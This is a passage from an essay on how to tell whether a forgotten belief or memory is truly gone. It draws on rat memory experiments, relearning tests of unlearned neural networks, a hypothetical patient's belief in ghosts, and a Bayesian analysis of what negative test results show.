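The scrubbed network seems to have kept a great deal when compared with random weights, but less than nothing when compared with the network that had only general training. Neither comparison is quite fair, since the network with general training had not learned the other two categories either, and may have had less earlier learning to interfere.

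Rosati and colleagues then took one scrubbed network, multiplied one group of its weights by 32 and divided another group by 32. The network uses only the product of the two groups' results, so its outputs stayed exactly the same, but the number of steps it needed to relearn fell from 280 to 25. The change neither added nor removed knowledge, so relearning speed must depend on something besides how much a network has kept. Savings in relearning equal the surviving fraction of a memory only if the learner learns at the same rate both times, and here the rate had changed.

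For the same reason, slower relearning isn't always a sign of better forgetting. In *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, Tran and Woo (2026) propose to measure unlearning by how far the network's error exceeds the lowest it can reach, summed over all the steps of relearning, and they try to make this sum as large as possible. But a network retrained without the data may learn it fairly quickly. A network that takes much longer has probably acquired an obstacle to learning, as Kodama and colleagues' distilled networks may have.

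### What a never-believer can tell us

The usual remedy is to compare the former believer with someone who never held the belief, as when we compare Ana with the cousin who heard the same stories but never believed them. A comparison like this would have prevented the mistake about the one-weight network, because another network with the same starting weight and no relevant past would also have learned in one step.

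The comparison is only as reliable as the match between the two learners. Rosati and colleagues tested two versions of a language model with 6.9 billion weights, one trained on text that developers had filtered to remove dangerous biology. They trained both on multiple-choice questions about the subject and counted the steps each took to first get 60 per cent of the training questions right. The unfiltered model took 125 steps and the filtered one 150, which is what we would expect if the unfiltered model had a head start. But when the researchers rescaled the weights as they had in BERT-Tiny, the unfiltered model took 225 steps and the filtered one 125. These are medians of three runs, and the researchers chose the scales to make their point. Still, hardly anyone would have thought to match two networks on the relative sizes of their weights, and two cousins differ in many more ways than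 that.

Even a perfectly matched baseline would show only that Ana's past had affected her, and the effect might be a residue of the belief rather than the belief itself. It would be better to compare her with a former believer who still had the fear but had certainly lost the belief. But to identify such a person, we would already need a test that shows a belief is gone.

### A misleading reminder

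An old memory is easier to tell from a new one if the reminder couldn't have taught what comes back. de Hoz, Martin and Morris (2004), in *Forgetting, Reminding, and Remembering*, trained rats to find a platform hidden in a pool, then damaged part of the hippocampus in some of them. When these rats next swam, they searched as if they had forgotten where the platform was. At the end of the swim, the researchers raised a platform, in the original place for some rats and on the opposite side for others. An hour later, both groups searched the original place.

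A platform on the wrong side can't have taught a rat to search the right one. Rats with an undamaged hippocampus did learn from the misleading platform, and began to spend more time on the wrong side. The damaged rats learned nothing from one such swim in an unfamiliar pool, so de Hoz and colleagues had good reason to conclude that the reminder had revived an old memory. (Rats whose hippocampus the researchers had destroyed completely did not recover the memory.)

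The therapist could try something similar with the grandmother's rule that ghosts keep away from a house with a grave in the garden. Suppose a persuasive medium tells Ana that ghosts gather round graves. If Ana is then frightened in a house with a grave, she may only be responding to the medium. If she is frightened everywhere except there, she must be relying on her grandmother's rule, because the medium told her the opposite. This would show that what came back was old, though it might be only a memory of the rule.

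A belief that comes back can also be partly old and partly new. *The computational nature of memory modification* describes rats that got anisomycin, the drug in Nader's experiments, after a reminder of something they feared. They showed less fear a day later, but by the sixth day it had returned. One explanation is that the drug weakened the memory without removing it, and that the rats then learned something from the reminder itself, which added to what was left. Similarly, a bad night might turn a remnant of Ana's old belief back into a full belief. It would then be misleading to say either that she had believed all along or that she had started from nothing.

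### When finding nothing counts

Some triggers are very hard to guess, so the worry about missing them is reasonable. *Can Forgetting Be Due to Changes in Engram Cell Plasticity?* (2022) describes work in which rats that had apparently lost a memory after a drug of this kind remembered again when they got another dose just before the test. Few people would think to test for a memory by giving the drug that seemed to have destroyed it. *Rethinking Memory Impairments* goes much further and argues that the right cues can restore most, if not all, memories that seem lost in such experiments.

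That may be true, but it doesn't follow that a failed search tells us nothing. Suppose the therapist thinks it equally likely that Ana's belief is dormant and that it is gone, so the probability of dormancy is 0.5. She has a test that gives a positive result 60 per cent of the time if the belief is dormant, and 10 per cent of the time if it is gone. (These numbers are invented.) A negative result therefore has a probability of 0.4 if the belief is dormant and 0.9 if it is gone. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a dormant belief after one negative result is:

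(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 0.31

If she uses three such tests and all are negative, it is:

(0.5 × 0.4³) / (0.5 × 0.4³ + 0.5 × 0.9³) ≈ 0.08

So if three tests fail to find the belief, it is quite unlikely to be there. This assumes that the tests are independent, meaning that a dormant belief missed by one is no more likely to be missed by the others. If the therapist does all three at lunchtime and the belief shows only at night, all three will miss it. If the tests always give the same result, the second and third add nothing and the probability stays at 0.31.

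A positive result is also less conclusive than it looks. After one positive test, the probability is:

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 0.86

That leaves one chance in seven that the belief is gone. If the therapist gets one positive and three negative results from four independent tests, the probability is only about 0.35.

With these numbers, she learns more from one positive result than from one negative result, which fits the original argument. But with a different test, she could learn more from a negative result. Suppose 95 per cent of people with a dormant belief in ghosts would have a racing heart if they spent a night alone in an old house, and so would 40 per cent of people without one. A racing heart would then raise the probability that she has the dormant belief from 0.5 to only about 0.70, while a calm night would lower it to about 0.08.

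Someone who says the test lacked the right trigger is claiming that it detects fewer dormant beliefs than the therapist thought. The objection is fair if he can name the trigger she should have used, because she can then try it. Otherwise it is as hard to test as Freud's claim that nothing in the mind perishes.

The main difficulty is finding the true percentages. Testing never-believers gives an estimate of the false-alarm rate, but that estimate is probably too low, because people who have lost a belief may keep a fear that never-believers lack. If 40 per cent of people who have lost the belief would test positive, instead of 10 per cent, a positive result on the first test would raise the probability that the belief remains only from 0.5 to 0.6.

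Learning how often a test detects a dormant belief is harder still, because it requires people who are known to have one. Researchers can deliberately hide knowledge in a neural network and check whether their tests find it. The closest equivalent in people would be to test believers who have agreed to conceal their belief, but a deliberately concealed belief may be easier to detect than one the person doesn't know she has.

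The calculation also assumes that Ana either has the belief or lacks it. If Schwitzgebel is right that she may be in between, mixed results could reflect her actual state rather than a flaw in the tests.

Another approach is to look for something people do only if the belief is gone. Hardt, Wang and Nader (2009) tried this with memory. They pointed out that a rat's failure to recover a memory doesn't show that the memory is gone, so they designed an experiment in which the memory's absence predicted a definite result. They concluded that anisomycin in the hippocampus had stopped rats from storing a memory rather than merely blocking access to it. To test Ana this way, the therapist might find an old house that is cheap because the neighbours think it is haunted. If Ana looks round it alone at midnight and comes out delighted with the price, she has done something we would hardly expect from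 a dormant believer.

### Choosing the tests

Looking inside the brain does not avoid these problems. *Transcriptional Analysis of Savings Memory Suggests Forgetting is Due to Retrieval Failure* (2020) combined relearning with measurements of gene activity and found evidence that forgetting is a failure of retrieval. *Default mode network connectivity predicts individual differences in long-term forgetting* (2025) used brain connectivity and concluded that forgetting comes from damage to stored memories. Both may be right about what they measured, but neither shows whether a particular person has kept a particular belief.

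The therapist would therefore do best to combine tests that go wrong for different reasons. Asking Ana the same question on three afternoons would reveal little more than asking her once. It would be better to ask her, watch what she infers, and measure her pulse at night, because these tests are unlikely to all go wrong for the same reason.

| Test | What it detects | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|
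| Report: ask her what she believes | A view that she is aware of and willing to state | A masked belief may not show, and the question may lead her to form a belief or give one up for the moment |
| Speeded judgment: make her answer in a hurry | An answer that comes to mind before she can check it | A fresh inference can slow her down, or catch her out, as much as an old belief can |
| Bodily reaction: measure sweating or heart rate | Fear or excitement | A habit, an alief or an upsetting subject can produce it, and she may stay calm only because the setting is wrong |
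| Inference: see what she concludes from new information | Whether she uses the claim as a premise | People also reason within stories they know to be false, and a believer may miss a conclusion |
| Relearning: time how quickly she, or a network, learns the material again | Anything that makes the material easier to learn, including savings from the first time | General ability can make relearning fast and new obstacles can make it slow, and what comes back may be a memory without belief |
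| Internal measurement: use a truth probe on a network, or light on an animal's brain cells | Stored information, or how a network is treating a statement now | Someone can store a claim without accepting it, a probe may respond to something other than truth, and stimulation may create part of what it seems to find |
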